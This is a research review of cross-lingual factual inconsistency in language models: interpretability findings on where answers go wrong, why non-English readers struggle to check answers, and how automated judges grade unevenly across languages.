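Wang and colleagues found this with a method called the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's numbers into words. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's numbers the same way, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there.

Researchers used 2,619 facts to test LLaMA2 in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M, a much smaller model, in seven. They also compared the numbers that different questions produced inside the model. In LLaMA2, these numbers began to differ around layer 9 between questions about a capital and questions about an official language, and around layer 12 between questions about the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain. But the same question in two languages produced similar numbers until about layer 28. The model therefore seems to identify the kind of fact requested, and then the fact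 itself, in a form that languages largely share, and to turn the result into a particular language only in the last few layers.

In LLaMA2, the words in the middle layers were mostly English, which made up 89.7% of its training text. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix, had words from English, French, Spanish and other languages in those layers. So the shared form leans towards the languages a model has seen most, which don't have to include English.

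When the models answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose towards the top in the middle layers, but a wrong one overtook it near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the last step is the main point of failure. But they looked for inconsistency where the model was right in English, which leaves out facts it never learned. Replacing the last layers with a simple calculation based on correct answers raised LLaMA2's average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%, which removed only about a sixth of the errors. A better replacement might remove more, but this result doesn't show that most errors arise in the last step.

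Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted all the errors of another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer ranked first in the middle layers, but the model then failed to express it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never ranked first. Some of those facts may be missing from the model. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, identified questions on which 23 models as a group did no better than guessing, either in English or in the local language.

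Lu and colleagues also found a weakness before the answer appears. When a model processes "The official religion in Thailand is", its top prediction in the middle layers is often "religion", before "Buddhism" replaces it. At layer 16, the word for the kind of fact was the top prediction for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages. The model was apparently worse at identifying what kind of fact was needed when the prompt wasn't in English.

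A last-step failure sometimes produces the right answer in the wrong language rather than a false statement, as when OLMo-2 wrote "London" instead of "Londres". Von Rad and colleagues found that this failure was common in languages that share English's alphabet.

### What these methods can establish

The logit lens shows that a word is readable at some layer, but not that the model uses it. The conversion is also designed for the last layer, and Lu and colleagues caution that it is unreliable in early ones. An answer could be present in a form the lens can't read.

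A stronger test is to change the numbers inside the model and see whether the answer changes. Lu and colleagues did this for the last step. Llama could translate 56% of the answer words but answered only 21% of the factual questions correctly. They averaged the model's internal numbers separately for translation and for factual questions, then added the difference between the averages while the model answered a factual question. This raised the share of correct English answers inside the model that came out correctly in the other language from 40% to 68%. The model evidently had some ability to translate that it wasn't using.

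This shows that the last layers affect the answer, but not that every failure starts there. Intervening in those layers might make up for a weak signal from earlier ones. Results from one model also may not apply to another. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, copied internal activity from an English sentence into the same sentence with a foreign-language name. This made answers more consistent in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters but not in one with 8 billion. In another family of models, it helped the large model but not the small one.

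### Does the model recognise the name?

The same experiment by Ai and colleagues tests the effect of names fairly directly, because it leaves the rest of the sentence in English. For example, a model might have to complete "Paris is the capital of", where "Paris" is written in Arabic or Tamil. The less similar the name's language was to English, the less closely the model's predictions matched those for the all-English sentence. In the Llama models, a different script made the most difference.

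Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 open models to translate the names in each fact, such as "France" and "Paris", between 17 languages. They also checked whether the models stated the fact correctly in both languages of each pair. The better a model translated the names in the questions, the more often it got the facts right in both languages, with a correlation above 0.7 for every model. When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time.

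That correlation could partly reflect how much text a model has seen in each language, since more text should improve both translation and recall. Recognising names is also clearly not enough for a model to recall a fact in both languages. Gemma 12B and Llama 8B passed the translation test for over 99% of facts but were right in both languages for only 64% and 60%. The test was lenient, since a model could pass by translating one of the two names in one direction, but nearly all the failures still involved a name that the model could translate at least one way.

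Liu and colleagues also added the English name in brackets after the original one, and accuracy rose in all 12 models. This is better evidence that names matter. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56% in OLMo 13B, which was trained mainly on English text, but only from 73% to 76% in Gemma 12B.

Script seems to matter more than how closely two languages are related. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used ECLeKTic, whose facts each come from a single language's Wikipedia, and another test of local knowledge. After they adjusted for how well each model read the question's language, answers were 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to be right if that language shared a script with the fact's source language. Belonging to the same language family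 made no significant difference.

For three of the models, they also put the name in its original spelling at the start of the reasoning. This raised ECLeKTic accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. It closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between different-script and same-script cases, so most of the script effect remains unexplained.

A model may miss a fact partly because a name is spelled in a less familiar way. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B two names, such as a person's usual name and a pseudonym, and asked in Marathi whether they belonged to the same person. When the names did belong to the same person, the model was right 35.1% of the time with both in Latin letters and 8.5% of the time with both in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It rarely mistook two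 different people for the same person, because it nearly always answered no.

They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts the right answer from the model's internal numbers. Though trained only on names in Latin letters, it was 92.5% accurate on Devanagari names (averaging its accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs, so that guessing would score 50%). The probe may have been relying on spelling, since a program that only compared spellings did equally well. But when Gopal and colleagues paired different people whose names were more alike, the spelling program fell to 80% and the probe was still 91% accurate. So the model held more information than its answers showed. Adding a fixed amount to the model's score for "yes" raised its own accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9%.

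Automatically converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters didn't reliably help. The conversion produced the usual Latin spelling for fewer than 5% of names, so the model was still processing unfamiliar spellings.

### The same favourite answer, with less confidence

Piratla and colleagues suggest that a model usually has the same most likely answer in both languages but gives other answers more often in one of them. Their explanation doesn't depend on locating a fault inside the model.

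In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash is asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It confidently gives the correct year, 1992, in Hindi, and its answers in other languages are scattered around 1992. If the model had no access to the fact outside Hindi, we would not expect those answers to fall near the right year.

In their mathematical version, both languages rank the possible answers in the same order, but the probabilities are flatter in the target language. If an answer has probability p in the source language, its probability in the target language is proportional to p^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. For example, if γ is 0.5, three answers with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% in the source language have probabilities of about 59%, 26% and 15% in the target language. Single answers from the two languages will then match only 52% of the time, but over many tries, the most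 common answer will almost always be the same in both.

Now suppose the target language favours the second answer instead, with 26%, 59% and 15%. Single answers will match 30% of the time, but the most common answers from repeated asking will almost never match. Asking repeatedly therefore helps distinguish the two explanations, because it makes the answers match more often if the languages share a most likely answer and less often if they don't.

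Piratla and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times. As they combined more answers, the answers in the source and target languages moved closer together. They estimate that their explanation fits about 90% of cases on ECLeKTic and about 95% on a multiple-choice test that mixed languages within a question.

### How far to trust the 90 to 95%

ECLeKTic answers are free text, so Piratla and colleagues converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They averaged these numbers separately for the source-language and target-language answers, then measured the distance between the two averages. A question fitted their explanation if this distance was about as small as the distance between sets of correct answers. But similar wrong answers, such as two nearby years, may also be close together. They also combined the answers from all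 eleven target languages before measuring, so averaging could hide a consistent error in one language.

The 95% is also higher than the share of questions with the same most common answer in both languages, because a question where those answers differed usually counted as only part of a mismatch. For example, if one answer got 60% of the responses in the source language but 40% in the target language, and another answer got the remaining 60% there, the question counted as 0.2 of a mismatch. If such questions typically counted as 0.3, a total of 5% would mean that the most common answers differed on about one question in six.

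When a question asks for a year, the answers can be compared without measuring their meaning. For these questions, the average answers in the source and target languages also moved closer together as the number of answers grew. After ten answers, three of the four models showed no significant difference in accuracy between source and target languages. This is the best evidence for the explanation, though it comes from only about 70 questions.

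Combining answers makes them more stable, so agreement should rise somewhat anyway. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this with models that use software tools. Taking a majority vote of five runs raised agreement between languages by about 5 percentage points and agreement within a language by 7 to 8. Those models were choosing actions rather than recalling facts, so the result doesn't refute Piratla and colleagues, but it is another reason to compare repeated answers within each language.

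With randomness turned off, Gemini consistently answers 1986 for Kreeda Bharti, which is another complication. Piratla and colleagues attribute this error to the setting. They may be right, because choosing the most likely fragment at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer overall. But the model's answers could also centre on 1992 without 1992 being its most likely answer.

Piratla and colleagues say that their analysis may apply only to languages that are well represented in training. One of their results is a reason for caution even with Hebrew and Indonesian. They expected that adding translations of a question to the prompt would steady the answers, and overall it helped. But when questions about facts from one of these two languages were asked in the other, five added translations lowered GPT-5's score from 46.6 to 31.0 and GPT-5 mini's from 26.8 to 14.6. The sample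 was small, and a prompt in several languages may itself be confusing.

Nobody knows what causes the extra scatter, but names are a likely contributor. Piratla and colleagues translated ECLeKTic questions but left the names in their original spelling, which recovered 60 to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost when the questions were translated. This suggests the two explanations are compatible, because a model that only partly recognises a name may retrieve the right fact but give it a lower probability.

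The original spelling could help for other reasons, though. It hints at where the fact comes from, and it undoes bad translations. In one question, the music festival "Rock Basement" had become "Rock Cellar". Whether the model has seen the name in a language before also doesn't fully explain whether it answers correctly. The number of languages in which a name appeared on the web had little relation to the number in which models answered correctly.

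### Does each language need its own copy of a fact?

All these explanations assume that a fact learned in one language is at least partly available in others. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by training models from scratch on equal amounts of English and another language. They mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and controlled how often each one appeared in each language.

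This let them estimate how much reading a fact in one language helps a model recall it in another. A score of 100% would mean that it helps as much as reading the fact in the language of the question. In a model with 360 million parameters, the score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic, so reading a fact 1,000 times in one language would help recall in the other about as much as reading it 59 times in that other language.

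Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the code numbers assigned to each word fragment. No knowledge carried over between the copies, even though their grammar, script and subject matter were identical. When they replaced Arabic words with their English equivalents but kept the Arabic word order, the score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. Writing Arabic in Latin letters had no effect. The gain came from using the same fragments for words with the same meaning, which may be why automatic spelling conversion also failed for Gopal and colleagues.

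*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained an English model further on Persian text after removing every mention of certain subjects. Very little of what the model knew about those subjects in English carried over to Persian. Frequent mentions in English were necessary for a fact to carry over, but not sufficient.

These results are hard to apply directly to the leading chatbots. When GPT-5 got a fact right in the source language on ECLeKTic, it also got it right in the target language about 79% of the time, so facts must often carry over between languages in that model. GPT-5 is probably far larger than the models in these experiments, and its training text almost certainly includes translations and pages in several languages. Gaber and colleagues deliberately kept translations of the same document out of their training text.

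Their results are also consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that languages share middle layers. A model can process two languages in similar ways and still fail to connect a rare fact from one with a question in the other.

### Asking again, asking in English, or retraining

The explanations lead to different expectations about what will help.

| Cause of the error | Ask again and take the most common answer | Ask in English | Retrain the model |
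|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise the name | Helps only if it partly recognises the name | Helps if the English name is familiar | Teach it to connect different spellings |
| The answer goes wrong in the last step | Little help if the mistake is a steady one | Helps, if the answer then survives translation | Teach it to express answers it already has |
| The right answer is the favourite but has low probability | Should help | Helps if the model is surer in English | Make its answers less scattered |
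| The model learned the fact in only one language | No help in the other languages | Helps only if that language is English | Teach the fact in more languages, or connect their vocabularies |

Results from Diskind and colleagues suggest that switching language does more than give the model more room to reason. Across two tests, reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points over answering directly. Reasoning in English raised it by 9 to 12 points, and asking the model to consider where the fact came from and choose a language accordingly raised it by 15 to 16. English is therefore not always the best language to reason in. The results don't show whether a model does better in another language because it stored the fact there or because it is more confident there.

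For speakers of Igbo or Hausa, the most useful missing evidence is whether a model's most common answer in their language is usually right. If that answer is wrong, asking ten times will only make the model look more certain of it.

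## Why are these errors harder for non-English readers to catch?

Suppose a model gives the Pennsylvania voter who reads only Spanish the old rule about undated ballot envelopes. Before anyone corrects that answer, the voter needs a reason to doubt it. The answer then has to link to a source the voter can read, or there has to be another source in Spanish that doesn't come from the same model. Finally, a report of the mistake has to reach someone who can fix it.

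Researchers have measured parts of this chain, mostly in widely spoken languages. For other parts there is almost no evidence.

### A reason to doubt the answer

The tone of a fluent answer may be one of the few clues that it is wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), GPT-4o answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. The prompt included confident and doubtful sample answers so that the model would signal how sure it was. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is", it was wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

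GPT-4o also used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers, compared with 42% of its English ones. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 14% of all its Mandarin answers were confident and wrong, against about 5% in English. Some of that gap exists because GPT-4o did worse in Mandarin overall (76% right, compared with 81%). The paper reports larger gaps for two Llama models, but the smaller one got only 23% of the German questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its German results probably reflect the test more than overconfidence.

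Rathi and colleagues then studied how people respond to the wording. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and left out Mandarin because the models rarely sounded unsure in it. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

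The Japanese result is the most worrying. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so "I think" may not sound like much of a warning.

To estimate the overall risk, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of confident answers that were wrong by the share of confident answers that people relied on. For GPT-4o, the estimated risk is 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. In French, people's caution offset much of the model's higher error rate. The calculation is rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions, and it assumes people are as likely to rely on a wrong confident answer as on a right one.

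GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may have different error rates. Models seldom say how sure they are unless someone asks, and people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. The participants had advanced language skills, so they could have looked things up in English. Someone who reads only Japanese can't do that and might behave differently. The study didn't include any low-resource languages.

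A newer study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), measured doubt in real conversations, but only English ones. It used a language model to classify what people wrote after 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something to check. In 28.7% of cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. Hedged wording raised the likelihood of such a response, relative to moving on, by only about 10%. The rate varied widely between conversations, and in a tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers.

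These users were questioning the chatbot itself, which doesn't verify its answers, and the records don't show whether anyone opened a link or searched the web. No one has measured how often speakers of Hausa or Igbo doubt a chatbot's answer, or what makes them doubt it.

### A link to follow

A reader who doubts an answer can start with its sources, if it cites any. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked models about disputed election claims, one in six Spanish answers had no link, compared with about 3% of English ones. Spanish answers also referred voters to official sources less often (69%, compared with 81%). The models refuted nearly as many of these claims in Spanish as in English, so Spanish readers usually got the right verdict but had fewer sources to check it against.

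When the model answered ordinary voting questions without linking to sources, only a third of its answers were accurate and complete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The researchers suggest that the model probably hadn't searched the web for these answers. A reader who knows this has reason to doubt an answer without links, but still has to find a source alone.

The gap can be much wider in a low-resource language. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of chatbots' answers about mental health, tested three of its questions in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. It cited nothing in a third of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones, so the problem isn't limited to low-resource languages. Google's AI Overview cited nothing in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged 8.6 to 10.2 sources in every language.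 Three questions are a narrow test, but Perplexity's results suggest that a chatbot doesn't have to cite fewer sources in Twi.

Some answers sound sourced but don't link to a source, such as "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." In the English conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Their detector often mistook other phrases for such appeals. Allowing for this, they estimate that appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by between 10 and 20 to one. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and the saved copies may have lost some links, so chatbots that search the web today probably include links more often. Still, English readers often get no link to check either.

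### A source the reader can read

A link to an English page is little use to someone who reads only Twi. *Sources of Truth* first counted links to websites with a national address, such as Japan's ".jp". These made up 38.0% of the links in Japanese and Spanish answers taken together, 20.8% in Ukrainian and Hindi, and 3.3% in Twi and Nepali. This count missed pages in the reader's language on other sites, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a US government health site. Including them raised the share from 11.3% to 46.2% for Spanish and from 2.5% to 37.6% for Twi.

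Multiplying these shares by the average number of sources gives roughly five suitable links per answer in Spanish and fewer than three in Twi. These figures may be too high. For example, English is Ghana's official language, so a page with a Ghanaian address may well be in English.

Chatbots also lean towards English sources when they answer questions about news. Suzgun and colleagues found that nine of the ten sites cited most by the six chatbots they tested were mainly in English, although five of the six BBC services that supplied the stories publish in other languages. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the Guardian together received 5.4% of the citations, while RBC, the most cited Russian outlet, received 2.2%. These shares are too small to show how many of the links a Russian reader could use.

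Some models also show the reasoning behind their answers. A reader might spot a wrong step there, such as a mistranslated word, but only if the reasoning is in a language they know. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (Shafique and Marchisio, 2026) tested models on maths problems in eight languages and instructed them to reason and answer in the language of the question. One Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic, and behaved similarly in Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Its final answers were nearly always in the right language, so an Arabic reader would get an Arabic answer with the reasoning in English.

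A smaller DeepSeek model switched languages as the problems became harder. It reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of the easiest Bengali problems but on only 1.6% of those at the next level. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the problems were harder. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% after a similar switch. Switching probably helped the model get the answer, but people who read only Bengali or Swahili could no longer follow its reasoning.

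*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that telling a model to think in German doesn't reliably work. Developers can force the language by writing the first words of the reasoning. When *MET* (2026) did this with a small Qwen3 model on moral questions, the model's performance fell by 2.17 points on average. The models in these studies are all open and mostly small, so the leading chatbots may behave differently. Even reasoning in a language the reader understands may not show how the model reached its answer.

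### Somewhere else to look

If the links don't help, the reader has to find an independent source, such as a professional fact-checker. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* listed 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, in 70 languages (Ryan, 2026). The number is falling. More than 30 projects stopped publishing in 2025, and only ten started.

Google Translate supports 249 of the world's about 7,000 languages, according to the University of Edinburgh. So at least 179 languages have machine translation but no fact-checking project in the Duke count. That number exaggerates the problem in one way, since the 70 languages with projects include most of the biggest, and many people read more than one language. But a language can have a project and still be poorly covered, because the projects are spread unevenly, with 61 in the United States alone.

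Many fact-checkers are also short of money and staff. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 76% said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had five or fewer full-time employees. The share that publish in only one language fell from 47.5% to 39.4% in a year, but some of this growth in multilingual publishing may depend on AI. More than half of the organisations use AI tools for translation, and 36.5% say these tools support languages other than English poorly.

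Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that many people have seen, so even a well-funded one would seldom have the answer to a private question. If an AI model gives one voter the wrong ballot deadline in a chat, fact-checkers won't see it, and the voter needs a reference work or an official website instead.

Wikipedia has editions in more than 340 languages, according to MIT Technology Review, but many of the small ones are full of uncorrected machine translation. Chatbots train on these articles and readers check facts against them, so if software mistranslated a date, a reader who looks it up may find the same mistake in both places. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) adds that some well-meaning contributors can't tell whether the text they post is accurate.

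Official information would be the best check on voting rules, benefits or health advice. MedlinePlus is available in Spanish, for example, and Nigeria's survey reports are available in English. But we lack a count of official information by language like the one for fact-checkers, so it is hard to say how often a Yorùbá speaker could check an answer about public services without reading English.

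### Someone to tell

There is even less evidence about what happens after a reader finds a mistake. De la Fuente and colleagues traced many of the election errors to specific, correctable sources, such as an outdated official page. They advise election officials to test chatbots regularly and report errors, and ask developers to give officials and researchers clearer ways to report them. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies voting information, but de la Fuente and colleagues warn that such partnerships focus on major national elections.

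All of this concerns American elections, and the proposed channels are for experts rather than voters. No comparable evidence shows how many readers report errors in each language, or whether a report in Hausa reaches anyone who can read it. A company could publish this information from its own records, along with how often a report leads to a correction, which outsiders cannot measure.

### What a weak link costs

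A simple calculation shows how errors and missed checks combine:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − chance of checking × chance that a check reveals the error)

In the election test, 29% of the English answers and 45% of the Spanish ones were inaccurate, outdated or incomplete. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the readers in each language check their answers, and that half of those checks reveal the problem. Readers would then catch a quarter of the flawed answers in each language, leaving undetected flaws in 22% of all English answers and 34% of all Spanish answers.

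Now suppose that only one check in five succeeds in Spanish, because sources are harder to find or read. The Spanish figure rises to about 41%, about 19 points above the English one. The model's extra mistakes account for 12 of those points, and the weaker checks account for the other 7.

Better Spanish sources would help only a little unless more people used them to check answers. If people check 28.7% of the time, the rate at which Biswas and Lin's users questioned an answer, undetected flaws come to 25% in English and 42% in Spanish. Making checks equally good in both languages would lower the Spanish figure only to 39%.

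The formula also unrealistically treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Most of the gap between English and Spanish came from omissions. A voter can look up a deadline that an answer states, but has no particular reason to look for an exception that it never mentions. Readers may also check more carefully when a mistake would harm them more, which would make the real figures better than these.

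### Checking a translation

People who read a translation face a slightly different problem, because they have the source but can't read it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them deliberately faulty, and chose which of two pictures matched each message. In one message, a woman stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation said "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered in lettering, and the wrong one showed handwritten sticky notes.

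Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't rate faulty translations as significantly worse than correct ones. They missed even errors visible in the English, such as "bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Visitors with some Spanish noticed the awkward English but not the changes in meaning. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Fluent readers noticed every type of error.

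Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who can't read the source often rely on a translation because they don't know what else to do, not because they are sure it is right. If so, warning them that translations contain errors won't help much unless they also get a way to check. The study included only 63 visitors who knew no Spanish and 36 who were fluent, and choosing pictures in a museum is a low-stakes task, so the result may not apply to a hospital or an asylum interview.

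Several tools try to provide a way to check. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four of them with people in the United States who read English but little or no Spanish. The participants saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of which needed correction. For each one, they decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review. They then decided again with one of these aids:

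- Error highlights, which mark suspect words in the Spanish text.
- A short explanation in English, written by a language model, of how good the translation is.
- A back-translation, in which software translates the Spanish back into English for comparison with the original.
- A table of questions about the original, with one set of answers from the original and another from the back-translation.

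The table follows the method in *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025). A language model lists the facts in the original sentence, and a second program removes any that the sentence doesn't support. Another language model then writes questions about the rest. For a sentence saying that the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the questions might be who declared it and when. If the Spanish version gives the date as 11 May, the answers to "when" from the two versions will differ, and the reader can see what changed.

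The results below come from 72 people, with about 18 using each aid.

| Aid | Right decisions before, % | Right decisions after, % | After: faulty translations, % | After: sound translations, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 54.6 | 75.3 |
| Explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 80.5 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 68.7 | 84.8 |

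Without an aid, people judged 50.9% of the faulty translations correctly, which is about chance. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved their decisions overall, but even with the best aid, they judged 31% of the faulty translations safe.

Ki and colleagues recommend the question-and-answer table, which had the highest final score. But the people who used it also started with the highest score, and they improved by 10.6 points, compared with 11.3 for back-translation. The two final scores were not statistically different, so a plain back-translation may be about as useful. The explanations helped people reject faulty translations almost as well as the table did, but people also rejected 29% of the sound ones, nearly twice as many as with the table. No group looked at the translations a second time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice.

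The highlights did worst, probably because they were on Spanish words. One participant didn't think they would be "helpful to anyone except people who already know Spanish".

Back-translation can introduce a new error that makes a good translation look bad, and it can also hide an error in a bad one. If software translates an English idiom word for word into Spanish, translating it back may restore the idiom even though the Spanish made no sense. The question-and-answer table has both problems because it relies on the same back-translation. Ki and colleagues consider hidden errors unlikely when the software is good. That is a reasonable assumption for Spanish, but not for Kanuri or Dinka, where models invented whole conversations when translating into English.

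More importantly, these participants were in the sender's position, able to read the original but not the translation. A Somali-speaking parent given translated hospital instructions by an English-speaking doctor can read only the translation, so a back-translation into English would not help. Ki and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the other aids. Explanations and questions would have to be in the reader's language. Error highlights might work better than they did in this study, because they would mark words the parent can read. Nobody has tested this, and it would depend on software that can find errors in Somali. For now, the aids are better suited to the doctor, who could use one before handing over the instructions.

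### The case for using the chatbot anyway

Many people read two languages and can use both to check an answer. A bilingual voter, for example, can ask the same question in Spanish and English and compare the answers. The museum study supports the idea that language skills help, since fluent Spanish readers noticed errors that others missed. So does the election test, where the English answer was more likely to be complete.

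It is unclear how often bilingual people compare answers across languages. Comparing also reveals an error only when the answers differ, and at least one model gave the old Pennsylvania ballot rule in both languages. Knowing some of a language helps only a little. Visitors who knew some Spanish made up 78% of the museum sample, and they still missed changes in meaning.

A fair comparison must also account for the English readers who don't check. If 28.7% of English readers check and half of those checks succeed, English readers catch only about 14% of the errors. Readers in another language who caught none would then be only slightly worse off, and the model's higher error rate in their language would matter more than this difference in checking.

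A flawed chatbot may still be better than what people had before. Even in Spanish, the models answered more than half of the voting questions accurately and completely and refuted most of the misleading claims. A lower success rate might still be an improvement for someone whose language has no fact-checkers and few official pages. Perplexity's Twi answers cited about as many sources as its English ones, including some that a Twi speaker may have struggled to find alone.

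None of these studies tests that argument, because none measures what people would have done without the chatbot. A Spanish-speaking voter might have phoned the county election office and got the right answer, asked a cousin and got the wrong one, or not voted. To find out, researchers could give some people a chatbot, leave others to their usual sources, and check what each group believes. For a language such as Twi, the result could easily depend on the question. The chatbot may find some readable pages about mental health, but none about a local deadline posted only in English.

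## Can developers and automated checkers catch what readers miss?

Developers can catch many errors that readers can't, because they choose the questions and can look up the answers first. But they can't read thousands of replies in dozens of languages, so they often use a language model as an automated judge to grade them. These judges can grade the same content differently in different languages, and researchers often don't check the judges in the languages with the least text.

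Some judges compare a reply with a correct answer that a person supplied. Others score a reply from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. Developers also use reward models, which give each reply a score that can guide the training of other models.

Automated checking is much easier with an answer key. A model grading a Yorùbá reply about Nigeria's fertility rate only has to find the figure in the reply and compare it with the official one. Without the key, it has to recall the official figure, and it was probably trained on much the same text as the model it is grading.

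A weak judge can hide a gap in accuracy between languages. Suppose a model gets 10% of its English answers and 20% of its Hausa answers wrong, and the judge detects 80% of the English errors but only 40% of the Hausa ones. If the judge never marks a right answer wrong, the measured error rate will be 8% in both languages.

### Judging claims without an answer key

Ahmad and colleagues tested how well models do the harder version of this job, using the same 1,500 claims as for their directional consistency scores. They asked each model to answer TRUE or FALSE and scored each claim by how much more likely the model was to answer TRUE than FALSE. The table below shows AUROC, the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the effect of a correction called RoSh.

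| Model | English | Seven other languages | Seven other languages with RoSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.872 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 |
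| Average | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 |

Every model did better in English than in the other languages on average. The gap was widest for the two smallest models, and Llama-3B's Arabic verdicts scored 0.523, barely better than guessing.

The information needed for the right verdict was often present inside the model even when its answer was wrong. Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe to judge the claims from the model's internal numbers, and it scored 0.871 for Llama-3B in Arabic. Across all eight models, the probe averaged 0.910 outside English and 0.935 in English, both well above the scores for the models' own verdicts. So models lose information on the way to an answer even in English, and they lose more in other languages. By this measure, a little over half of the language gap comes from weaker information inside the model, and the rest comes from information that is there but doesn't reach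 the answer.

The probe may overstate what the models know. It was trained on 750 labelled claims with the same sentence templates as the test claims, so it could have picked up shortcuts, such as which languages are most often the right answer to questions about official languages. RoSh is better evidence because the verdict still comes from the model's own last step.

RoSh assumes that a model separates true claims from false ones in every language, but that outside English it does so along a direction the last step doesn't use. Ahmad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. In English, true claims have the value 2 and false claims −2 on the direction the last step uses. In Arabic, true and false claims alike have values of 4 or 6 on that direction, so the verdict is no better than chance. On a second direction, which the last step doesn't use, the true Arabic claims are all at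 7 and the false ones all at 3. Centring the Arabic points on the English average and turning them by 90 degrees puts every claim where its English version is.

In a real model, the correction is:

new numbers = (old numbers − average for Arabic) × R + average for English

R is the rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection, that brings 750 Arabic claims as close as possible to their English versions. It can't stretch or squash anything, so it can't add or remove information about which claims are true. RoSh applies the formula at up to three layers, with a separate R for each layer and language, and doesn't change the model's weights. The claims must be paired correctly. When Ahmad and colleagues matched each claim with the wrong English one, the models did much worse than with no correction.

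With RoSh, average accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%. Of the claims a model judged correctly in English, the share it got wrong in another language fell from 15.7% to 12.3%. Llama-3B's Arabic score rose sharply to 0.841, but the Arabic scores of Mistral-7B (0.674) and DeepSeek-67B (0.658) stayed poor.

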